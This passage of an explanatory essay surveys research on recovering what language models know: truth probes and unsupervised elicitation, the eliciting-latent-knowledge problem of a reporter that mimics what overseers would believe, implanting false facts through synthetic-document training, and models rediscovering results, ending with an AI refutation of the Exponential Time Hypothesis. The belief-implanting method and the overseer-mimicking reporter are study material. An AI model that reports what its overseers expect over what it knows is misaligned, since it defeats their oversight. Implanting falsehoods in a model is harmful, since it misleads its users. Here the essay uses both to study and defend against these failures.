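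*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, reports discouraging results for methods that use no labels or only labels for much easier questions. When prompts for mathematics problems mentioned a character who agreed with one solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and changes of tense by less than 2. On politicians' claims, nearly every method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy, even when prompted about accuracy. Combining many probes or adding labelled easy questions helped only in some cases. In preliminary tests, cluster normalization did not change the paper's conclusions.

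Demanding more consistency doesn't solve this either, because errors can be consistent too. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for finding labels that are logically consistent and help predict one another. In one of its tasks, the labels from human annotators were perfectly consistent but only 60 percent accurate. If every handbook, data sheet and training course gave 60 °C, that error would also be highly consistent.

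### When the labellers share the error

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, described the problem of labels before most of this work. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might replace the diamond with a copy so that the camera image looks normal. The AI could not predict the images correctly without representing the theft, and the researchers want to train a second component, a reporter, to reveal it.

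People can label only the cases they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would do well on those. A direct translator converts the information in the AI's internal states into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the camera images. Their answers match whenever people are right and differ when the copy fools people.

If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters get the same penalty, and training could produce either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls it "perfect aliasing" when two possible meanings of the labels agree in every case. It describes probes trained only on cases where the true answer was also the answer the instructions called for. Only cases where those answers differ can help show which one the probes read.

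If the labels contain shared mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower penalty than a probe that reports the truth. Suppose people label 10,000 statements and all make the same mistakes on 20 of them. A probe that reports the truth with 99 percent confidence gets a penalty of 0.01 on each of the 9,980 correctly labelled statements and 4.6 on each of the 20 mislabelled ones, for a total of about 192. A probe that reports the labellers' beliefs with the same confidence gets a total of about 100.

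The second probe won't necessarily win. A linear probe can't memorize 20 unrelated exceptions as easily as a large network can, so it may fail to fit them if the model has a strong truth direction. But the experiments with Alice suggest that models can also represent opinions as directions. If the model has a direction for what people generally believe, the probe can use it to fit all 20 mistakes at once.

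Scattered mistakes are much less harmful. If labellers flip 10 percent of labels at random, the best score falls to 0.9 for a true statement and rises to 0.1 for a false one, but the boundary between them stays at 0.5. *Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?* (2025) found that moderate label errors leave the main structure of a trained classifier largely intact. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) found that the middle layers of networks trained on corrupted labels can keep information that generalizes better than the networks' outputs.

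*SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, measures whether label errors tend to occur on the same questions as the model's errors. It subtracts the rate of label errors on questions the model gets right from the rate on questions it gets wrong. The result is near zero if the errors are independent. If people and the model learned the same false limits from the same handbooks, the result would be high, and training on the labels would reinforce the model's errors.

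Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to tolerate imperfect labels:

- penalize a reporter only when a person is confident that its answer is wrong;
- train another AI to point out how the person might be mistaken;
- recheck or discard the few labels that have an unusually large effect on the reporter;
- train many different reporters and investigate if any of them reports a problem.

The first of these would do little against a universally wrong belief, because people are usually confident in what everyone believes. A critic could help if it had inferred the truth or detected conflicting evidence. Checking influential labels works best when mistakes are rare, and relabelling helps only if someone can find the right answer.

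Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator might always give the same reassuring reply. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the reporter picks at random among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the images. Its answers would vary without revealing anything the AI knew.

### What tests on misconceptions leave open

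Testing whether a truth probe can detect misconceptions requires questions on which popular belief and truth differ, but common test designs remove many of them. For example, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discards questions on which a model's ordinary answer disagrees with the accepted truth. This makes sense for lie detection, where the goal is to recover what the model says when it has no reason to lie. But a high score on such a test doesn't show whether the probe can detect errors the model repeats sincerely.

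Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) come closer in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They compared false statements that people of earlier periods believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light waves, with false statements on the same topics that those people would have rejected. They trained their probe on 1,600 ordinary statements with correct modern labels. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

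After Llama 3.3 70B was trained to speak as historical characters, the probe gave old beliefs a score of 0.43 and statements that were true both then and now a score of 0.86. Training had raised the score for old beliefs by only 0.05, from about 0.38. A probe that gave every falsehood a low score would have put them nearer 0. However, comparison statements that nobody believed had similar scores, so the topic or the plausibility of the wording explains the old beliefs' scores better than their former popularity does. The direction that separated old beliefs from these comparison statements was also almost perpendicular to the truth direction.

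This suggests that a probe trained with correct labels can distinguish truth from what some group once believed. But modern text mostly rejects the aether, so the statements did not test minority-correct beliefs in this model. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is. *Believe It or Not* shows that probes can rate false facts as true after researchers implant them in a model, so a truth probe is not a fixed standard either.

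Labelled misconceptions could provide better training cases. If labellers mark "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" as false, training would penalise a probe for following popular belief instead of the truth. Enough such examples would help separate truth from both popular belief and the most common claim in the corpus, but not from what the best-informed people believe, because the labels come from those people's conclusions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that a probe may capture the labellers' choices instead of what the model represents.

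### What a probe can recover

Training the probe for the minority-correct version of the solvent problem doesn't require knowing the true limit. Labellers could use other chemicals, including some whose common limit they know is wrong. The probe could then score every plausible limit for the solvent. It might rank 45 °C first if the model learned the safety bulletins and represents their claim as more credible than that of the handbooks. *Inside-Out* shows that a probe can pick out a correct answer that the model almost never writes, but its probe did so on only about one in six of the questions where every sampled answer was wrong. The success rate on popular errors could be higher or lower.

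When the belief is universally wrong, even a perfect direct translator can report only what the model has worked out. If the model has connected the report of an accident at 52 °C with the claim that 60 °C is safe, its activations might contain some sign of doubt. But if the danger comes from an untested reaction with a new alloy, the activations contain no information about it.

A probe may give a confident score even when the model lacks the answer. Canavan and colleagues tested a similar case by mixing mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. Every method that used no labels for the task was about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. A high score for 60 °C would therefore be poor evidence that the limit is safe. A probe trained on labels from people who trusted the same handbooks could repeat their mistake while appearing to confirm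 the model's answer independently.

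## False facts implanted by training, and whether models can detect them

Nobody could say exactly how many texts taught the advisor its false belief about the solvent, or what else it learned that conflicts with that belief. Researchers who implant a false fact write the new text, test the same model before and after training on it, and choose how much the claim conflicts with what the model already learned. If models detect falsehoods by their conflict with other knowledge, claims that conflict more should be easier to detect.

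### How to implant a false fact

The method in *Believe It or Not* starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. The description includes supporting evidence and consequences, because an isolated claim leaves obvious questions open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law. A language model then writes and revises news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world.

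The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents (about 20 million tokens) mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without the web texts, the model tended to mention the false fact in unrelated conversations. They tested 24 facts spanning four levels of plausibility and implanted them one at a time.

| Grade | Facts | Example of an implanted claim | Conflict with earlier training text |
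|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F) | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Event before the model's training text ended | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022 (they rejected it) | Contradicts reports of the event |
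| Event after it ended | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 (the regime fell) | None, because no earlier text covers the event |

For comparison, the researchers tried two quicker methods. One was to state the claim in a prompt, chosen as the most effective of 20 written to be convincing. The other was to edit the model's internal numbers directly to link a subject with a new fact.

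### Using the false fact in other tasks

A model that had only memorized a sentence about cakes would repeat it when asked but would not use it elsewhere. The researchers therefore asked for code for a smart oven, for safety rules in a bakery kitchen, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the true one.

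The models trained on documents and the prompted models both used the false claims in such tasks, but less reliably when the claims were blatantly false. Direct editing mostly failed. Models trained only on English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

This wider use depended on varied documents. When the researchers replaced them with the same number of paraphrases of one description, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but it used the false claim much less in the indirect tasks.

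### Self-criticism and longer reasoning

Prompted models lost most of their apparent belief when the researchers told them they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Models trained on documents lost only a little of theirs when given the same instruction.

The researchers also showed each model a text containing its false belief and asked what was wrong with the text. The model trained on the Kansas claim raised a confused objection about whether courts were still blocking an abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model replied that 59 percent of voters had rejected the amendment.

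Asking models for criticism did help them identify blatantly false claims. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. In some cases, models found more errors when told that another model had written the text. This is mildly encouraging for an advisor that reviews another system's work.

More thinking time made almost no difference to the model's belief in implanted facts, and no method of extending it reduced belief consistently. The researchers implanted six facts, two from each grade except the last, in the reasoning model Qwen3-32B. They asked it for up to 30 steps of reasoning, increasingly rigorous analysis, or thinking that simulated anything from five seconds to a full working day. They also forced it to use a fixed number of tokens, up to about 1,200, beyond which it only repeated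 itself.

The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in 10 percent of cases or fewer. These switches were usually to the truth when the implanted claim was blatantly false, and to the falsehood when it was plausible. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, but its answer was still 450 °F. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning doesn't reward models for questioning their own firm beliefs. Later models may be better at this, but in tests of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models held the false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones.

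### Debate and outside evidence

*Believe It or Not* describes a debate test in which Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the implanted fact was false. Models trained on the false documents kept their beliefs, while prompted models often gave theirs up. Some of the trained models tried to convince Claude, citing details from the documents. Of the implanted beliefs, only some of the blatantly false ones were fragile.

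Weak arguments may explain part of this result. In the printed debate about Kansas, Claude argued that a 52–48 vote was too close to bring in a strict abortion ban immediately. A narrow majority can pass an amendment, so this isn't a contradiction. Claude did not cite the actual vote result, which would have been a much stronger objection.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports a similar result under a simpler form of pressure, in which a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed. Models trained on documents about a single false fact kept asserting it more often than models given the fact only in their prompt.

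*Believe It or Not* also presented models with established facts that were incompatible with the implanted claim. The models usually gave vague answers that accepted both, for instance that the matter required a "nuanced understanding". A model can therefore fail to conclude that the implanted claim is false even when it is shown conflicting evidence.

Detailed documents weakened belief in the implanted fact more than arguments did. Belief fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth. However, a search that returned the false account had a comparable effect on the original model, which had not been trained on the false fact. The models were deferring to whatever the search returned, so an AI advisor that retrieved a mistaken handbook could lose a correct belief in the same way.

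### Conflict, quantity and style

The probability a model assigned to a false fact before training predicted how well the fact could be implanted. The researchers measured this probability by giving the original model questions with one true and one false option. On most tests, it accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation in success among the 24 facts. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a weaker predictor, apparently because they didn't reflect some conflicts that affected the probabilities.

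Models usually adopted the false belief after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Blatantly false claims benefited from more documents. For plausible claims, a smaller set of documents repeated many times worked as well as 40,000 different ones. For one blatantly false claim, about a supposedly common comment in computer code, replacing 40,000 different documents with repetitions of 2,000 reduced belief from 80 to 50 percent.

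Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with each other mattered much more for implanting a belief than making the documents realistic. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the belief on some tests, but the researchers caution that this rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the technical style may not have been what mattered. If these results apply to ordinary training text, a few thousand handbook pages that all give the same wrong limit in the same terms would effectively teach a model that falsehood.

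### Traces inside the model

Ordinary truth probes can rate implanted facts as true, though less often when the claims are blatantly false. But the probes gave similar results for prompted models, which abandoned their claims under pressure, so a high probe score is weak evidence that a model firmly believes a claim.

The researchers then trained a probe to find implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 other facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics at a time and tested it on the one left out. It detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the original training text ended and three of the five about earlier events.

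The model mostly kept asserting the subtle technical claims when questioned, but they still looked different inside the model. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web text does, and the probe relied partly on features related to how normal or unusual something is, so this difference may not mean that the model doubted the claims. A false limit learned from ordinary handbooks would not produce this difference.

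*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* also looked for hidden doubt, by translating activations from a model's middle layers into words and counting words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". In Qwen3-8B models, the count was low for the falsehood a model had been trained on but higher for other falsehoods. The training had apparently removed the sign of doubt only for the implanted claim. The comparison is imperfect because the models would not assert the other falsehoods themselves, so the researchers had to use text written by a different model.

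The same models also became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. Training a model on one false story may therefore weaken its ability to recognize others, even on unrelated subjects.

### Differences from beliefs that everyone shares

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that an implanted belief may be a role the model is playing. *Believe It or Not* offers some evidence against this. It tested models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. Models instructed to pretend that a claim was true often stopped pretending, while models trained on documents asserting a claim still treated it as true if it was subtle or about earlier events.

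Llama had usually read the truth before it was trained on the false facts, so an implanted belief should be easier for it to detect than a universally wrong one. If a model that has read how Roman concrete works can't recover the answer by reflection, a model that never read it is unlikely to either.

The experiment may underestimate how well models can recall minority-correct beliefs. The false documents came in a concentrated block after pretraining, and none of them gave the correct answer. In an ordinary corpus, the safety bulletins would be mixed with the handbooks throughout training, so the true limit might remain easier to recall.

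The false claims about events after the original training data ended come closest to universal errors, because all the training text about those events was false. The specialized probe missed all of these claims. But the researchers had chosen surprising real events, so the false versions, in which nothing surprising happened, were already likely under the model before it was trained on them.

Claude, arguing for the truth, also had two advantages in the debate that an advisor would lack. It had not been trained on the false documents, and its instructions specified which claim to attack. An advisor that had learned the same falsehood would probably agree with the agent and have no reason to start a debate. In one respect, though, the test was too demanding, because it required Claude to persuade the other model. An advisor that could block the plan to warm the tank, or alert a person, would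 not have to persuade the agent.

### When answers and decisions differ

All these tests assume that researchers can tell which belief a model is using. Tian and Rizoiu found that direct questions can mislead them about this. Their card game, mentioned earlier, has eight cities, one of which is a country's capital. The model never sees the whole board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and a fixed program picks the city that best fits the answers.

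The training text for the smaller Qwen models contained 465 true statements about each targeted country's capital and up to 1,000 false ones. With 1,000 false statements, *r* in this text was about 0.32, which made the false capital a minority-correct belief. Qwen2.5-0.5B preferred the false capital on every direct test, but the program picked it in only 21.3 percent of games, compared with 6.9 percent after truthful training. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the false capital on 99.4 percent of direct tests, but the program picked it in only 2.8 percent of games.

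The rules of the game explain only part of this gap. Any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so the false capital usually needs at least three of those four answers in its favour to beat the true one. On a single question where the cities differ, the trained Qwen model favoured the false capital 42.4 percent of the time. If the answers were independent, at least three of four would favour it about 21 percent of the time. But even the single-question rate of 42.4 percent is far below the 100 percent on direct tests.

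The wording of the training text probably explains much of the rest. Tian and Rizoiu used only five sentence patterns, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and their direct tests asked the model to complete similar sentences. The questions in the game took a different form, and the false statements had less influence on the model's answers to them. *Believe It or Not* found the same pattern when it trained models on paraphrases. The false belief spread to indirect tasks only when the training documents were varied.

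Even training on varied documents may not change how a model behaves. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The documents changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly, but not their behaviour on related tasks. Attitudes may generalise differently from specific facts, such as a baking temperature.

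The opposite mismatch is more worrying for an advisor, because a model can give the right answer and still make decisions influenced by the falsehood. With 500 false statements per country, Qwen2.5-0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct choice to the false capital. Two truthfully trained models differed in this way in only about three games.

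A direct question shows which answer is more probable but not by how much. Before the false training, the true capital in these cases was about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one. Afterwards it was only about 1.2 times as probable. It was still the more probable answer in every direct comparison, but a slightly different question could lead the model to give the false one. Similarly, an agent could give 45 °C as the solvent's limit when asked and still use 60 °C in a heating schedule.

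Later correction restored the models' answers but not their decisions. In the most striking case, corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 percent of direct comparisons but chose the right card in only 10.8 percent of games, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. The two rounds of training seem to have damaged their ability to play at all, since they did badly even on questions where the true and false capitals required the same answer. They chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, so the result is poor evidence that a hidden false belief was still guiding them. When the true statements had stayed in the training text beside the false ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7 percent.

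The bushfire experiment gives clearer evidence that a narrow check can miss a false story. Models claimed that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers, although most of the prompts never mentioned arson. Only seven of the 15 repeated the posts' figure of 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight. During further training, replies giving exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but many gave 133 instead, and wrong decisions based on the reported number rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text also got worse at these decisions, so the posts probably don't account for the whole increase.

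Again, giving the models evidence worked better than questioning them. When Tian and Rizoiu included the correct legal categories in the prompt, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts contained the claim that police had arrested people for arson, though three still had the wrong number of people charged.

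## Reaching correct answers that no text in the corpus states

Models rarely used reasoning to reject an implanted false fact, even when the truth had appeared in earlier text. When a belief is universally wrong, the corpus contains no correction, but the right answer may still follow from other facts in it.

Suppose every handbook gives 60 °C as a solvent's temperature limit. A chemistry paper reports that a tankful of the solvent gives off 1 kilowatt of heat at 35 °C and that this output doubles with every 10 °C. The tank's manual says it loses 0.1 kilowatts for each degree above a room temperature of 25 °C. At 40 °C, the solvent produces 1.4 kilowatts and the tank loses 1.5, so the solvent cools. At 45 °C, both figures are 2 kilowatts. At 60 °C, the solvent produces 5.7 kilowatts and the tank loses only 3.5, so the solvent keeps heating itself. The limit is therefore 45 °C, although neither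 the paper nor the manual states it.

### Combining facts from separate documents

A model might make such an inference during training, without being asked. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing a city's name with a code and training a model only on distances between that city and known ones. The model could then identify the coded city as Paris, and it used this to answer other questions about it. The prompts contained no distances, and the model wrote out no reasoning before answering.

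Identifying the city requires combining several distances. If one example puts it about 5,800 km from New York, it could be anywhere on a circle around New York. Adding a distance of 9,700 km from Tokyo narrows the location to the two points where the circles around New York and Tokyo cross, and a third distance, such as 3,200 km from Cairo, shows which point is correct.

Ordinary training probably favours this inference because the model has already learned roughly where Paris is. Once it treats the code as another name for Paris, it can predict all the distances, even ones it has not yet seen. That lowers its penalty faster than memorizing each number separately would.

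In other experiments, a model trained only on the results of single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and a model trained on a function's inputs and outputs could define the function and compute its inverse. But the ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns.

The solvent would be a harder case. Every training example in the city experiment was about the coded city, whereas the solvent's heat output and the tank's heat loss might each appear on one page among billions. The city experiment also had no examples that named a wrong city. If thousands of pages had said that the coded city was Lyon, training would have rewarded the model for answering "Lyon" to a direct question, even though the distances pointed to Paris. The experiment shows that models can combine scattered facts, but not that they would give the resulting answer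 when the corpus explicitly states a false one.

### Models trained on old text

Researchers can use historical language models to test whether a model can go beyond its corpus, because the training text predates later discoveries. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

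The language model talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. A "modern twin", trained on web text with the same design and amount of computing, did better on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut the twin's lead roughly in half, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

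The researchers have not yet reported a test on a scientific discovery. The closest is a test of programming, which is new to talkie because its training text predates digital computers. They showed historical models a few example programs in Python and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than models trained on web text, and every correct program was either a simple single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model could also make a one-character change by luck in 100 attempts.

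Later facts had also leaked into talkie's training text. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws, with some wrong dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes how such leaks happen. Libraries add stamps and catalogue notes to old books, and modern publishers add their own details. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot can also bring in modern ideas, because developers often use text written by modern models. For their model, TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues filtered out such additions and used example answers made almost entirely of words from pre-1913 passages. They still consider it difficult to remove every leak. Even one leaked sentence could spoil a test of whether a model can make a discovery on its own, though a few would hardly affect a general language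 test.

In *Machina Mirabilis* (2026), Michael Hla tested discovery directly by training a model on text from before 1900 and giving it the key experimental observations that led to modern physics. The model produced fragments of quantum and relativistic ideas, but no sustained reasoning. The fragments are hard to evaluate. Choosing those observations from everything physicists had measured by 1900 gives the model a large hint, and a reader who knows the right theory, as a physicist in 1900 did not, will notice a promising sentence among many useless ones.

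### A moving Earth in Earth-centred text

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, went further back, to astronomy before Copernicus. De Bernardis trained a 110-million-parameter model on 2,851 books not catalogued as astronomy or science, after removing passages that mentioned ideas such as the Earth's orbit. A second version received further training on Earth-centred astronomy, including works by Aristotle and Ptolemy. Each version then completed 1,680 sentences in an old-fashioned style, such as one about why planets sometimes seem to move backwards.

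The claim that the Earth moves appeared in 8.3 percent of the first version's responses and 5.7 percent of the second's, but it was clear in only 4.2 and 3.3 percent. One response included the words "the whole earth moves on its axis" in a confused passage about Saturn and the zodiac. About 94 percent of the output was only partly coherent, and De Bernardis does not present these results as a rediscovery of Sun-centred astronomy.

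Leaks could explain much of this. The version with no astronomical training mentioned the Earth's motion more often. Its books included fairly recent literature, where the keyword filter could easily have missed a passing remark. Ancient astronomers also discussed a moving Earth in order to reject it. Aristotle describes the Pythagoreans' belief that the Earth circles a central fire, and Ptolemy argues against a daily rotation. Unless the filter removed those passages, the second version's training text contained the correct idea, presented as an error.

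De Bernardis also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same astronomical texts. Afterwards, it wrote in a premodern manner more often, but the share of those premodern answers that put the Earth at the centre stayed fairly stable. This looks more like a change of persona than a change of belief. The experiment could not have shown a rediscovery, because the model's earlier training data already included modern astronomy.

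### Too weak, or incapable in principle?

None of these historical models made a discovery, but all of them are weak. Luo and colleagues compared several models on ARC, which consists of multiple-choice questions from school science tests. Most have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
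| Hla's model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so its failure to work out quantum theory is not evidence that language models cannot do so. GPT-2 XL has half as many parameters and did clearly better on the easier questions, so size isn't the only handicap for Hla's model. Historical models learn from less text, much of it badly scanned, and the questions use modern language and sometimes modern facts.

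Researchers can build larger historical models, but they may run out of old text before one is strong enough for a fair test. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a GPT-3-level model and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. That would be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far below today's best models.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, argue that some discoveries are beyond language models of any size. They distinguish abduction, which proposes a new rule to explain a surprising result, from deduction, which works out what follows from known rules, and induction, which finds a rule in repeated cases. Their example is Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of *E* = *hν*, where *ν* is the radiation's frequency and *h* is a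 constant. Classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate infinite energy, and his assumption avoided this. Balani and Panda argue that neither deduction nor induction could have produced it. Planck made the assumption because the alternative was physically unacceptable, whereas keeping a bad rule has no physical consequences for a language model with fixed weights.

This argument isn't convincing. In October 1900 Planck found a formula that fitted measurements of the radiation, and in December he introduced the energy units to explain it, so he reached much of his result by induction. A system also doesn't have to be troubled by a contradiction to act on it. A programmer can have it discard any assumption that leads to infinite energy, and training can reward a model for doing the same.

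Balani and Panda were responding to Zahavy's *LLMs Can't Jump*, which argued that models lack the bodily experience behind Einstein's thought experiments about falling. They also describe a reply by Zheng-Xin, who pointed out that Richard Feynman later derived the equations of general relativity largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. So an answer that one scientist reached by a leap may be derivable from a different starting point. This makes it more plausible that models good at deduction could reach such answers, although Feynman knew which equations to expect.

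### Rediscovery or recall

Researchers could avoid the weakness of historical models by asking a modern one to rediscover an old result, but a modern model's training data already contains that result. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers gave an open model with 20 billion parameters two rival explanations and asked which one was a reinterpretation of the existing theory. They used three episodes from the history of physics and two they constructed, with 12 trials for each. In some trials they replaced every name with a meaningless one, and in others they also withheld statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data.

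| Episode | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativistic mass or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. The researchers conclude that the model behaved on these episodes as though it were recalling the answer instead of judging the explanations. Relativity was the exception, and they think the model recognized it from the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), which looks the same whatever the variables are called.

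The constructed episodes suggest that recall is only part of the explanation. No history book describes them, yet hiding the names cut accuracy from 83 to 25 percent. Names carry meaning, so an explanation is harder to judge when arbitrary labels replace words such as "mass" or "dust". Some of the drop on the historical episodes may have the same cause.

Still, the quasicrystal result shows how easily a modern model could seem to rediscover something it had only read about. Choosing between two explanations is also much easier than coming up with one. An unsolved problem makes a better test, provided there is a reliable way to check the answer.

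### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently solved such a problem by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the most widely used assumptions in theoretical computer science.

The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "*x* is true or *y* is true or *z* is false", with at most three variables per condition. The task is to determine whether some setting of the variables meets all the conditions. With *n* variables, there are 2^*n* settings. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page on open problems, the best known method in August 2026 took about 1.307^*n* steps. For 100 variables, that is about 4 × 10^11 steps, compared with 1.3 × 10^30 settings, but each extra variable still multiplies the time by 1.307.

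In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that 3-SAT requires exponential time, meaning there is a constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm for it needs at least 2^(*cn*) time. A stronger version, which implies the original, states that as the number of variables allowed per condition grows, the best possible time gets arbitrarily close to 2^*n*.

Researchers used both versions to argue that other problems are hard. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives several examples. One is finding *k* people in a network of *n* who all know each other. If the hypothesis were true, no method could do this much faster than checking every group of *k* people.

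The reasons for believing the hypothesis were fairly weak. Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch gave them in notes from around 2024, published in the blog's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Gasarch wrote that the hypothesis was widely believed and that many people had looked for a much faster algorithm without finding one. The only other argument in its favour was Gasarch's own opinion. Gasarch wanted a theorem linking the hypothesis to many other problems, like the one for the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP, but doubted that such a theorem was possible.

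A few experts had expressed doubts in print. In *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the slides of a talk from about 2014, Williams said the strong version was false and called this "the minority opinion". The original hypothesis could still be true if the strong version were false, but Williams also gave a 20 percent probability to P = NP, which would mean that some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Anyone who accepts that estimate must give the original hypothesis at least a 20 percent chance of being false. Fortnow reported the estimate on the blog Computational Complexity (2018) and considered it almost 20 points too high. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), on the same blog, Fortnow had written that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like the strong version, but that computer scientists were unlikely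 to disprove them soon.

### How the models refuted it

Proving the exponential time hypothesis would have required ruling out every algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, so a single such algorithm was enough to refute it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of one on October 16 without human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens to find it, roughly the length of a hundred novels. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a separate refutation on October 26.

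OpenAI's algorithm takes time

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

where O( ) allows for a constant factor. What matters is the exponent divided by *n*, which the hypothesis said could never fall below some fixed *c*. Leaving out the constant factor and using base-2 logarithms, log log *n* / √log *n* is 10/32, or 0.31, when log *n* is 1,024. It falls to 20/1,024, or 0.02, when log *n* is about a million. It keeps falling towards zero, so it eventually drops below any *c* one might choose.

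When log *n* is 1,024, the puzzle has 2^1,024 variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (conditions). The algorithm therefore won't speed up any real computation, and nobody could have discovered the error by running it and timing it. Only a proof could show that the algorithm eventually becomes faster.

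The mathematics behind the refutation seems to have been published already, though nobody had combined it in the right way. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including studies of tensors, matrix multiplication and a number system called the octonions. One of these, from 2024, had proved that two conjectures in related areas could not both be true. The citations are consistent with the refutation following from published work, but they don't show what the model used, because researchers worked with Claude on the final text.

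### Why a proof checker is independent of the corpus

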